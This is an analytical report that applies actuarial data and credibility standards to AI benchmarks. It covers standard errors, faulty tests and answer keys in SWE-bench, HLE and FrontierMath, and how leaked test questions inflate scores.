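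Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well, but they should not do this on the questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and reserving 20–30% for the final test. A benchmark of 500 questions would then have only 100 to 150 for the final test, and a score of 80.9% would have a standard error of 3.2 to 3.9 points instead of 1.8. An evaluator with few questions would do better to adjust the instructions on a different set.

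Nobody seems to have counted how often AI laboratories report error bars. NIST says only that "some presentations of benchmark results" omit them. The nearest measurement covers academic work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Laboratories may do better or worse. They do poorly at reporting the settings needed to repeat an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared results that both developers and outsiders had reported, and found that outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields for these settings and developers filled in none.

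An actuary has only a few more obligations here. Under ASOP 25, an actuary should disclose the credibility procedure "whenever appropriate in the actuary's professional judgment", and may assign full, partial or zero credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. A laboratory following an equivalent rule could still publish a score without an error bar if someone had decided the error bar was unnecessary. A firmer rule would be easy to write for benchmark scores, because anyone with the results for each question can calculate a standard error in seconds.

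### Enough training data

A developer can't use 1,082, or any similar number, as a target for training data. Those formulas show how precisely data estimate one quantity, such as a claim frequency, while a model has to learn thousands of things from its training data. ASOP 25's advice on homogeneity does carry over. Data may contain segments that don't resemble the whole, and an actuary can sometimes predict better by treating them separately. The insurer's 40,000 claims were far more than full credibility required, but only 270 of them involved electric cars. The actuary would have learned little about electric cars from another 40,000 claims for petrol cars.

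Training data should count as enough when they cover the groups and situations in which people will use the model. More text usually makes a model better overall, but the total is a poor guide to how well the model will work for a particular use. Consider a developer with a million patient records who wants a medical assistant to work in 10 languages, for 8 age groups and 50 common complaints. That is an average of 250 records for each of 4,000 combinations. If most of the records are in English and concern adults, hundreds of the combinations may have no records at all. The developer should list the combinations that matter, count the records in each and collect more where there are few. The developer can also train the model once with half of a group's records and once with all of them. If the model is noticeably better for that group with all the records, collecting more would probably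 help.

Models carry over what they learn from one kind of data to another. A model that has read a lot of English medicine and a moderate amount of Swahili may answer medical questions in Swahili quite well, even if it has seen little Swahili medical text. This resembles an actuary who has little data on a group and gives most of the weight to outside data. But the actuary chooses the weights, can explain them, and has to consider whether the outside data are similar enough. In a neural network, the training process determines how the data are combined, and nobody can read off how much of an answer about a Swahili-speaking child came from records of English-speaking adults.

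So the developer has to test each group separately, with enough questions in each to keep the standard error small. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 246 test questions per group, or almost 5,000 for twenty groups. Testing all 4,000 combinations this way would take nearly a million questions, so the developer would have to choose the combinations where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, and disclose which ones it left out.

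### Errors that more data cannot reduce

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks people care about, and they rarely are. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Many reuse existing exams. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can calculate with awkward numbers. An insurer's past claims aren't a random sample of next year's claims either, and under ASOP 25, actuaries should consider whether recent data predict better than old data. But the past claims at least come from the business that the actuary is pricing.

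The effect of a poor sample shows up in the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The variance is the chance error from having a limited number of questions, and it is the square of the standard error. The bias is the amount by which the score would still be wrong, on average, however many questions there were. Suppose a model can really solve 75% of tasks of some kind, but a fifth of the benchmark has leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%, so the bias is 5 points. If the benchmark grows and the leaked share stays the same, the error barely changes:

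| Number of tasks | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5 points | 5.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |

The larger benchmarks are worse in one respect, because they would make readers more confident in a wrong score. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval around the measured score would still include the true score of 75% about one time in five, but with 5,000 it would almost never do so. A sample of 100 tasks that the model had never seen would have a standard error of 4.3 points and no bias from leaks, so its typical error would be smaller than that of the 50,000-task benchmark.

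Faulty grading has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median entry's repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified. That rate would lower a score of 78% by about 14 points, nearly eight times the standard error. Bias that raises two models' scores equally cancels out when they are compared, but the share of rejected repairs differed between entries by about 2 points, more than the usual gap between neighbouring entries.

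Published intervals normally leave all of this out. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing generative AI, states that its intervals don't cover mistakes by the AI that grades the responses, and that situations missing from the test cases cannot affect the reported rate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question answering, also reports intervals for sampling error only, and states that uncertainty about the grading affects the scores themselves.

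Industry data are a biased guide to any particular insurer, and the Bühlmann credibility formula allows for this by giving them less weight the more insurers differ. But the formula assumes that the insurer's own data are right on average. If the insurer had recorded every tenth claim twice, its claim frequency would be 10% too high, and each additional year of data would increase Z and pull the estimate further towards the wrong figure. An actuary therefore has to find and correct such errors before working out how much weight to give the data.

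## Checking data for errors and deciding what to do about them

Under section 3.3 of ASOP 23, an actuary looks for errors by reviewing the data, which means examining their obvious characteristics. The Actuarial Standards Board admits that a review may not find every defect, but the actuary should do one unless it is unnecessary or impractical. For example, the actuary may decide that a review is unnecessary if an auditor has just tested the same claims file. An actuary who skips the review has to disclose that, give the reason and explain how the omission limits the use of the work.

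### What a review involves

The actuary starts by establishing what each data element means. In the motor claims file, "payment date" could be the day the insurer approved a payment or the day the money left its account, and "claim cost" may or may not include legal fees. No row looks wrong under either definition, but an actuary who assumes the wrong one will miscalculate the price even if the data are correct.

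Next, the actuary makes a reasonable effort to find questionable values and significantly inconsistent relationships. A driver aged 140 is a questionable value. A payment dated before its accident is an inconsistent relationship, since each date looks normal by itself but their order is wrong. The actuary should also consider comparing the file with the one used for last year's analysis, if the two should agree. Suppose last year's file had 900 claims for one month and this year's has 600 for the same month. Every remaining row may look fine, so the actuary would find out that 300 claims are missing only by comparing the files.

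Under Section 3.8, the actuary does not have to audit the data, determine whether a supplier falsified them, or collect more data just to search for errors. If someone in the claims department invented fifty plausible accidents, the actuary could miss all of them and still comply with the standard.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The engineers who checked the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified did much more than a review, but they still missed many errors. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and its hidden tests are the ones the projects' own programmers supplied when they fixed each problem. A model has to pass all of these tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem, while others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

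The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty tests and vague task descriptions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of its tasks. Three engineers checked each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the new version's error rate as "relatively low".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more thorough check of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they raised. The review found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, serious enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

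About 49 of the 82 tasks had *narrow tests*, which require details that the description doesn't mention. One task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The model has to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmers wrote a new function for this, called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load a function with that name, so they crash if the model chose another name, even if its program works.

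Another 26 or so had *wide tests*, which check for things the task description doesn't ask for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description mentions one bug, where a function that solves a certain kind of equation leaves out zero when zero is a valid solution. But the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, and the hidden tests cover all three, so a model that does exactly what the description asks can still fail.

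The 82 tasks are a minimum, since this audit did not cover the other 362. The 59.4% rate probably doesn't apply to them, because o3 would have failed most tasks with impossible tests. But even with only these 82, if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

Because the auditors chose tasks that o3 struggled with, they were also unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that about one in five programs previously counted as solutions on SWE-bench were wrong when checked with stronger tests. Nearly half of the wrong programs had faulty logic that happened to work on the original test cases. Errors can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and an audit that looks only at failures will mostly find the errors that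 lower them.

### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. To support the recommendation, it reported that models had memorised fewer of Pro's solutions, but it did not report any check of Pro's tests.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests require a wrong answer. A check called "is not one of" should return true when given the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the tests pass only if it returns false. The project's programmers had made this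 mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI then checked these in two ways. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name lenient tests as the problem. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a commentary by the software vendor Hyrax.

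The hidden tests in both benchmarks come from the history of software projects. As OpenAI now explains, programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. ASOP 23 puts the definition of each data element at the start of a review. Here, asking what a hidden test is would have taken little effort and given a reviewer reason to suspect SWE-bench Pro before opening a single task.

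### Wrong answer keys

Question-based benchmarks have similar problems with their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Before finalizing it in April 2025, they offered rewards for error reports and removed every question that people correctly flagged, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs notes that they replaced some of these questions from a backup pool. Under Scale AI's rules, anyone who publicly posted a question or an error became ineligible for a reward. This helped keep the questions from leaking, but it also discouraged people from warning other users about errors.

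The reward programme left many errors in place. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They revised another 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores, but others had wrong answers in the key. One question concerns a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. In theory every piece is accepted, a rate of exactly 1, but the key gave a lower rate because computer chips can introduce tiny numerical differences.

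On the text-only questions, the corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the main results by 7.8 to 11.5 points. The order of the models hardly changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. These results need some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, one of which was in the comparison. They also used AI models to help check the questions, so the new answer key may favour answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

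Epoch AI underestimated the errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update released in June dealt with errors in 42% of them. The earlier and later figures may not count the same kinds of error, but the second reviews seem to have missed most of the errors.

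Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain errors. Suppose somebody writes 1,000 questions and records the wrong answer for 50 of them. A strong model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and never gives any of the 50 wrong answers. It is therefore marked wrong on 95 questions with correct recorded answers and on all 50 with wrong ones. If the benchmark keeps only these 145 questions, 34% of its recorded answers are wrong, compared with 5% in the original set.

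Auditors can use the same arithmetic to decide quickly which items to check first. Yue and Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). An auditor who started with those 69 would have to read only about 1.3% of the questions.

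Models' disagreement with the answer key is a reason to check a question, but it doesn't settle which is right. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude criticised. On 94 questions that all twelve tested models missed, at least eight models agreed on the same other answer, but the objection to the key held up in only 59 of these cases. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% in a shuffled comparison.

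Checking every item takes more time, but not an enormous amount. Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) built *INS-ActBench*, a benchmark of 12,050 questions from the exams of 16 actuarial associations, and revised 9.65% of the questions during quality control. Their checkers spent about one minute on most questions and three on each spreadsheet or programming task. That comes to roughly 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person.

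In ASOP 23's terms, most of this was a review. The checkers asked whether each question was clear and complete and whether its answer matched the original exam's, but a minute is too short to redo a long actuarial calculation. Chen and colleagues also had five people with actuarial training each answer 300 of the questions, which took about 20 hours per person, or four minutes per question. At that speed, one person would need about 800 hours to solve the whole set. The five scored 83% on average, so when a solver disagrees with the key, the solver is often wrong. An audit would therefore need several people per question, or at least a second opinion on each disagreement.

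### Five possible decisions

After checking data for errors, an actuary has five options under section 3.4 of ASOP 23. The simplest is to accept the data as good enough for the analysis. The audit in *From Small to Large* left 125 of the medical questions suspect. Removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points but changed the order of the twelve models in only one place, where two had been tied. It would therefore be reasonable to keep the questions for ranking these models, but not for measuring how often a model is wrong, because a few points matter a lot when a model already scores around 87%.

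If the data aren't good enough, the actuary may be able to get additional or corrected data. Scale AI did this with its backup questions, and Epoch AI did it with the new version of FrontierMath.

The actuary can also adjust the data, or leave them alone and widen the range of results. The model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified solved about 405 of the 500 tasks. Removing the 82 flawed tasks leaves 418. If the model failed all 82, it solved 405 of the 418, or 97%. If it passed all 82, it solved 323, or 77%. From the headline score alone, a reader can tell only that the corrected score is between 77% and 97%, probably towards the top. The laboratory has the result for each task and could calculate the exact figure. An actuary would have to disclose such an adjustment and any significant bias that remained, including the likely size of that bias if they could reasonably determine it.

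An actuary who thinks the data probably contain significant defects should try to find out what checks others have done and, if those aren't enough, arrange a more extensive review before completing the work. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, by which time laboratories routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models. An actuary isn't expected to foresee every defect either, but one who suspected serious errors would have to investigate them before publishing.

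Finally, the data may be too poor for the job. The actuary should then find different data, do only the parts of the work that the data can support, or decline the work. With HLE, for example, a laboratory could do part of the work by leaving out the 689 unsettled questions and reporting a score on the other 1,811. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If a regulator requires an actuary to use unsuitable data, ASOP 23 allows the actuary to do so but requires the relevant disclosures.

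### Data checks in ordinary companies

Few companies seem to work through these steps. Wang, Irion and colleagues surveyed 185 people in the EU who work on machine-learning systems for *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026). From a list of activities, 66% chose filling in missing values, but only 50% chose verifying that data are accurate and reliable. Respondents explained that thorough checks take a lot of resources, so accuracy checks are often partial or selective. Companies that will have to meet Article 10 of the AI Act are therefore starting from a low level of checking.

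Filling in a missing value is an adjustment, which an actuary would have to disclose if it was significant. Many of the respondents would struggle to do so, since 41% named a lack of documentation as a problem. Their main reason for dealing with poor data, cited by 68%, was its effect on model performance. That is sensible, but people who care mainly about the score have little reason to look for errors that can raise it, such as a wrong answer key. The percentages are rough because Wang and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts and online groups, and because some of those who don't check accuracy may have colleagues who do.

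Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*. One manager said that by the time data reach the modelling team, "no one really knows who validated what". That would be a serious obstacle under ASOP 23, which requires the actuary to consider earlier checks when deciding whether to skip a review or arrange a deeper one. An engineer said the team drew diagrams of where its data came from only "when something goes wrong". Another said they wanted to fix a model that performed badly for some groups, but the business wanted to keep it in use, and the matter became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Most of the 14 worked in areas such as banking, transport and auditing, so their accounts are weak evidence about the leading AI laboratories, which have more money and staff for checking data.

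### Which errors a review would catch

A review of obvious characteristics would have caught some important errors. A simple program can find the ten pairs of questions with identical text in MedBullets, one of the sets of medical questions in *From Small to Large*. A program could also list every function name that appears in a hidden test but not in the task description or the existing code, which would have flagged the pylint task. A person would still have to review that list, because a good programmer can sometimes work out the expected name from the surrounding code. For the SymPy task, comparing the description with the original programmers' note would have shown that the note lists three bugs and the description covers only one.

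Other errors look normal. Finding a wrong answer in a mathematics key means solving the problem, and finding a lenient test means writing a faulty program and seeing whether it passes. The mistake in the "is not one of" test is easier to spot, since any programmer who read the test would notice it, but only an audit would have someone read every test.

Errors in training data can be even harder to spot. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about official texts whose publishers had later corrected them. When a model gave one of the two versions, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. For example, the EU's rules on plastics that touch food originally stated that a test was not mandatory. A correction made it mandatory, but all five models repeated the original. The uncorrected page is well written, consistent and from an official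 source, so a reviewer would pass it. A developer would find the error only by collecting the corrections and comparing them with the training data, and section 3.8 exempts actuaries from collecting data just to search for errors.

ASOP 23 does not require an audit, so a developer who followed it word for word could miss many of the worst errors described in this section. The exemption is reasonable for actuaries, because insurers pay claims from their records and have their own reasons to keep them accurate. Benchmarks have no similar everyday use that would expose their mistakes. For benchmark scores, the rule should require auditing at least a random sample.

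A sample audit need not be expensive. If five engineers each spent an hour on every task in a random sample of 100, the audit would take 500 hours. If they found 30 flawed tasks, the true share of flawed tasks in the benchmark would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that the benchmark needs repair. A random sample would also include tasks that models usually pass, so the engineers could find tests that are too lenient as well as tests that are impossible to pass.

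It is less clear who should pay. Benchmarks are often free, and their makers may have moved on to other work by the time somebody finds an error. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* said they had audited the whole benchmark, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and got no reply from its makers. A laboratory that pays for an audit bears the whole cost, while its competitors also benefit. OpenAI and Alibaba have paid anyway, but a company that tests its own models has more reason to look for errors that lower its scores than for errors that raise them.

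Laboratories that use a benchmark score to promote their models should pay for auditing the benchmark. Several could share one audit of a popular benchmark, and 500 hours of engineers' time is little compared with the work of building a model. Someone outside those laboratories should choose the sample, so that no company can direct the auditors towards the tasks its own model failed.

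## Test questions that end up in training data

A benchmark with a perfect answer key still gives a misleading score if the model trained on its questions. An audit of the benchmark can't find this problem, because the questions look the same whether or not a model has seen them. The evidence is in the training data, which only the developer has for most leading models.

### How the questions get in

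Benchmark makers usually publish their questions so that anyone can use them, and pre-training collections include much of the public web. A question can enter the training data through a blog post about a model's mistakes, a research paper that prints it as an example, or a copy of the whole benchmark. With programming benchmarks, the answers may be in the training data even if the developer has removed every copy of the benchmark. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from open-source projects, and OpenAI points out that many developers train on those projects' code, which may include the original fixes.

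Post-training data can contain test questions too, especially when a developer gets the data from somebody else. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, checked its training examples against ten benchmarks and found 3,321 that matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. All of them came from the same synthetic dataset. Models that write training data can also copy test questions into it. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a collection of about 160 million synthetic documents, a search found 17 that contained questions from the benchmarks GSM8K or MMLU. The model that wrote them had presumably learned the questions in its own training.

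Developers mostly search for leaks by matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, looked for any eight consecutive words or word fragments that a training document shared with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark contains the question about a school shop that starts with 7 boxes of 12 pens and sells 50. This search would find a web page that quotes the question, but would miss one that asks how many pens remain when a shop sells fifty out of seven dozen. A model that learns to answer the reworded question has also learned to answer the test question. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search misses paraphrases and translations, so its highest rate of matches, 0.026% of documents, suggests only that word-for-word copies are rare.

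Some developers also search for training examples that resemble benchmark questions in meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using a program to shortlist such examples and an AI judge to identify those that gave away a question or its answer. The developers removed 20,671 post-training examples, which were only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of those in the 30 benchmarks checked. The share of training data that is contaminated is therefore a poor guide to the share of a benchmark that has leaked.

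The most thorough search covered Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of its pre-training data and all of its post-training data for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but give a model enough information to solve it. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they tested the decontamination methods that developers have published, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

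The scores may still be valid despite these results. One MBPP task is to write a program that turns a list of lists into a single list, a standard exercise in programming courses. Any large collection of code will include solutions, and most human programmers have practised it too. This sort of practice is legitimate if a developer claims only that its model can write common short programs, but MBPP is the wrong evidence for a claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

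Spiesberger and colleagues also found word-for-word copies, which are harder to excuse. At least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic scores, has since fixed the error. *Olmo 3* (2025) says decontamination focused on *midtraining*, the last part of pre-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. The puzzles were in post-training data, which is used after midtraining.

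### Practising for a test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a score without training on any test questions, for example by training on 10,000 new problems about shops and pens written in the benchmark's style and answer format. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this *benchmaxxing* and use *benchleaking* only when the test questions themselves enter the training data.

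*IndustryLLM* (2026) is unusually open about a similar practice. Its developers built a model for industrial purchasing and used its mistakes on a benchmark called IndustryBench to decide what training data to create. They removed exact copies of the test questions, but disclose that the benchmark had guided their work and was no longer "a strictly blind testbed". If they had reported only their search for copies, readers would have thought the score was more independent of the training data than it was.

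Altered questions can reveal this kind of preparation. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a recent programming benchmark, and changes their requirements or starting code. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder for any model, which could account for some of the drop.

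It isn't always clear whether a model has seen a test or only practised for it. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task requires a model to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention any. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so the model could have known them without seeing the tests. But an AI judge also found unstated test rules in the model's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. That is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that the tests were in the training data.

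In both cases the score overstates how well the model will do on other tasks. A search of the training data can find leaked questions but will miss benchmaxxing, while testing the model on fresh or altered questions can expose both.

### Models that reproduce the test

The clearest evidence of a leak is a model that can write out test material that nobody has given it in the conversation. In February 2026, OpenAI tested for this on SWE-bench Verified with its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and hidden tests, and had it question the three models for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information they revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away.

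All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so readers can't work out how much the leak added to any model's score.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the option and guessed roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A human Django expert might know that too, but such knowledge helps much more on the benchmark than it would at work, where a programmer fixing a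 new bug can't look up how somebody later solved it.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Many SWE-bench tests require details that the description leaves out. A model that has seen the original fix can supply those details, so contamination helps a model more when the tests are flawed.

Qin and colleagues looked for questions from 20 benchmarks that had leaked into the training data of four *base models*, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. For each test question, they gave the model a few solved examples followed by the question, and let it keep writing after it answered. A base model will naturally continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether the model made these questions up or reproduced others from the same test.

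They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution as well as the problem, so a different program that worked just as well didn't count.

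Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval under this rule, along with 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval. The other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of it. ERNIE often continued through a test in its original order, and copied the typo "examble" from one problem. A model is unlikely to learn the order of the questions from scattered quotations on web pages, so the training data probably included whole copies of the tests, possibly by accident.

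Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents the model as "a clean research baseline", meaning one with no later training. Researchers can add their own training and measure the improvement. But the model can already recite most of the GSM8K test, so improvement measured on GSM8K may be weak evidence of how well the training method works.

### How much exposure raises a score

A model trained on a test question may still get it wrong, or might have answered it correctly without that training. To measure how much exposure to test questions adds to a model's score, researchers need to know how the model would have scored without it.

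An early approach was to write a new version of an old test. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues published GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. If a model does clearly worse on the new problems, its score on the old ones is probably inflated. However, the comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, and it can't show whether the inflation comes from leaked questions or from optimizing the model for the benchmark.

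Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, instead controlled which answers each model saw. In each of 2,048 invented tasks, the model chooses one of four values to complete a small program. A private list determines which value is right, and the task contains no clues to it, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and should score about 25%. Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to each half. For every task, Singh compared the version that had seen the answer with the version that hadn't, so the gain can't come from the leaked tasks being easier.

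Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The largest gain was for Gemma 4 31B on database queries, from 25.0% to 35.7%. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the effect. Gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh also renamed the tables and fields, so rewriting a leaked benchmark is not enough to remove the effect of the leak.

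You can't correct a real score by subtracting these figures from it. Singh repeated each training example 32 times and used arbitrary facts as answers, whereas a model can often work out the answer to a real test question. Singh also notes that the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary leaks from the web.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing there. They then mixed in paraphrases at a rate of 4 in 10,000, which they estimate is typical of real training data, and accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

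So a partial leak can raise a model's score on questions that never leaked, even if the model is no better at anything else. The effect varies a lot, and on the programming exercises in MBPP, paraphrases raised accuracy on the unseen half by only 7 points. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports no consistent difference between models trained on web text with and without the documents that matched benchmarks. There may have been too few leaks to matter, or text matching may have missed the paraphrases and left them in both versions of the text.

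### Looking for leaks from outside

A customer, regulator or journalist rarely has the training data, so they can only study how the model behaves. Qin and colleagues detected test questions in ERNIE's training data this way because Baidu had released the model itself and it reproduced the test. A model may still have trained on the questions even if it doesn't reproduce them.

Statistical methods are meant to detect weaker traces. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods, mostly on models whose training data they knew. Many benchmarks have a training portion, which developers may train on, and a test portion, which they should not, so an auditor has to find out which portion the model was trained on.

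*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the benchmark with similar text that the model did not train on. If the model predicts the benchmark better, the method classifies the benchmark as training data. This works if the two texts are similar, but an auditor usually has only another portion of the same benchmark for comparison, which may be harder or differently written. The method wrongly identified the training portions of MMLU and DROP as text that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had trained on.

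*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* uses another model to generate the comparison text. A benchmark is too small to train this generator well, so the generated text looks artificial, and the method mostly detects that difference. The method gave the right answer in 12 of 32 tests with about 2,000 documents each, and in 23 when the generator was trained on nearly all of the original data.

*CoDeC* shows the model a benchmark question alone, then again after another item from the same benchmark. The extra item usually helps with unfamiliar material because it shows the style and vocabulary, but it helps less, and may even hurt, if the model has memorised the material. CoDeC can roughly separate large bodies of training text from unseen benchmarks, but it gives nearly the same result for the training and test portions of one dataset.

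Overall, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. A method that gives the same result every time can be right half the time. In one group of 16 tests, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference always classified the data as not used in training, CoDeC always classified it as used, and each was right eight times. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods can't replace open records of where training data came from.

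These three methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which commercial providers often hide. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a version of CoDeC that needs only the words the model predicts. The auditor gives the model the start of a document and asks for the next word or word fragment, both with and without three other documents from the same dataset placed before it. The auditor then counts how often the extra documents turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and how often they do the reverse.

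A small model gained 2 correct predictions and lost 11 on a patent text from its training data, but gained 10 and lost 1 on a newer patent text. Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues use the text each document shares with the others to choose 16 positions in it where a change is more likely. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 requests, few enough for an outsider to run.

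In tests on eleven open base models, the method was given one dataset that a model had been trained on and one that it hadn't, and it correctly identified the training dataset about 95% of the time. This is easier than identifying the portion of a benchmark that leaked, because the unseen datasets were newer than the models and may have differed in other ways too.

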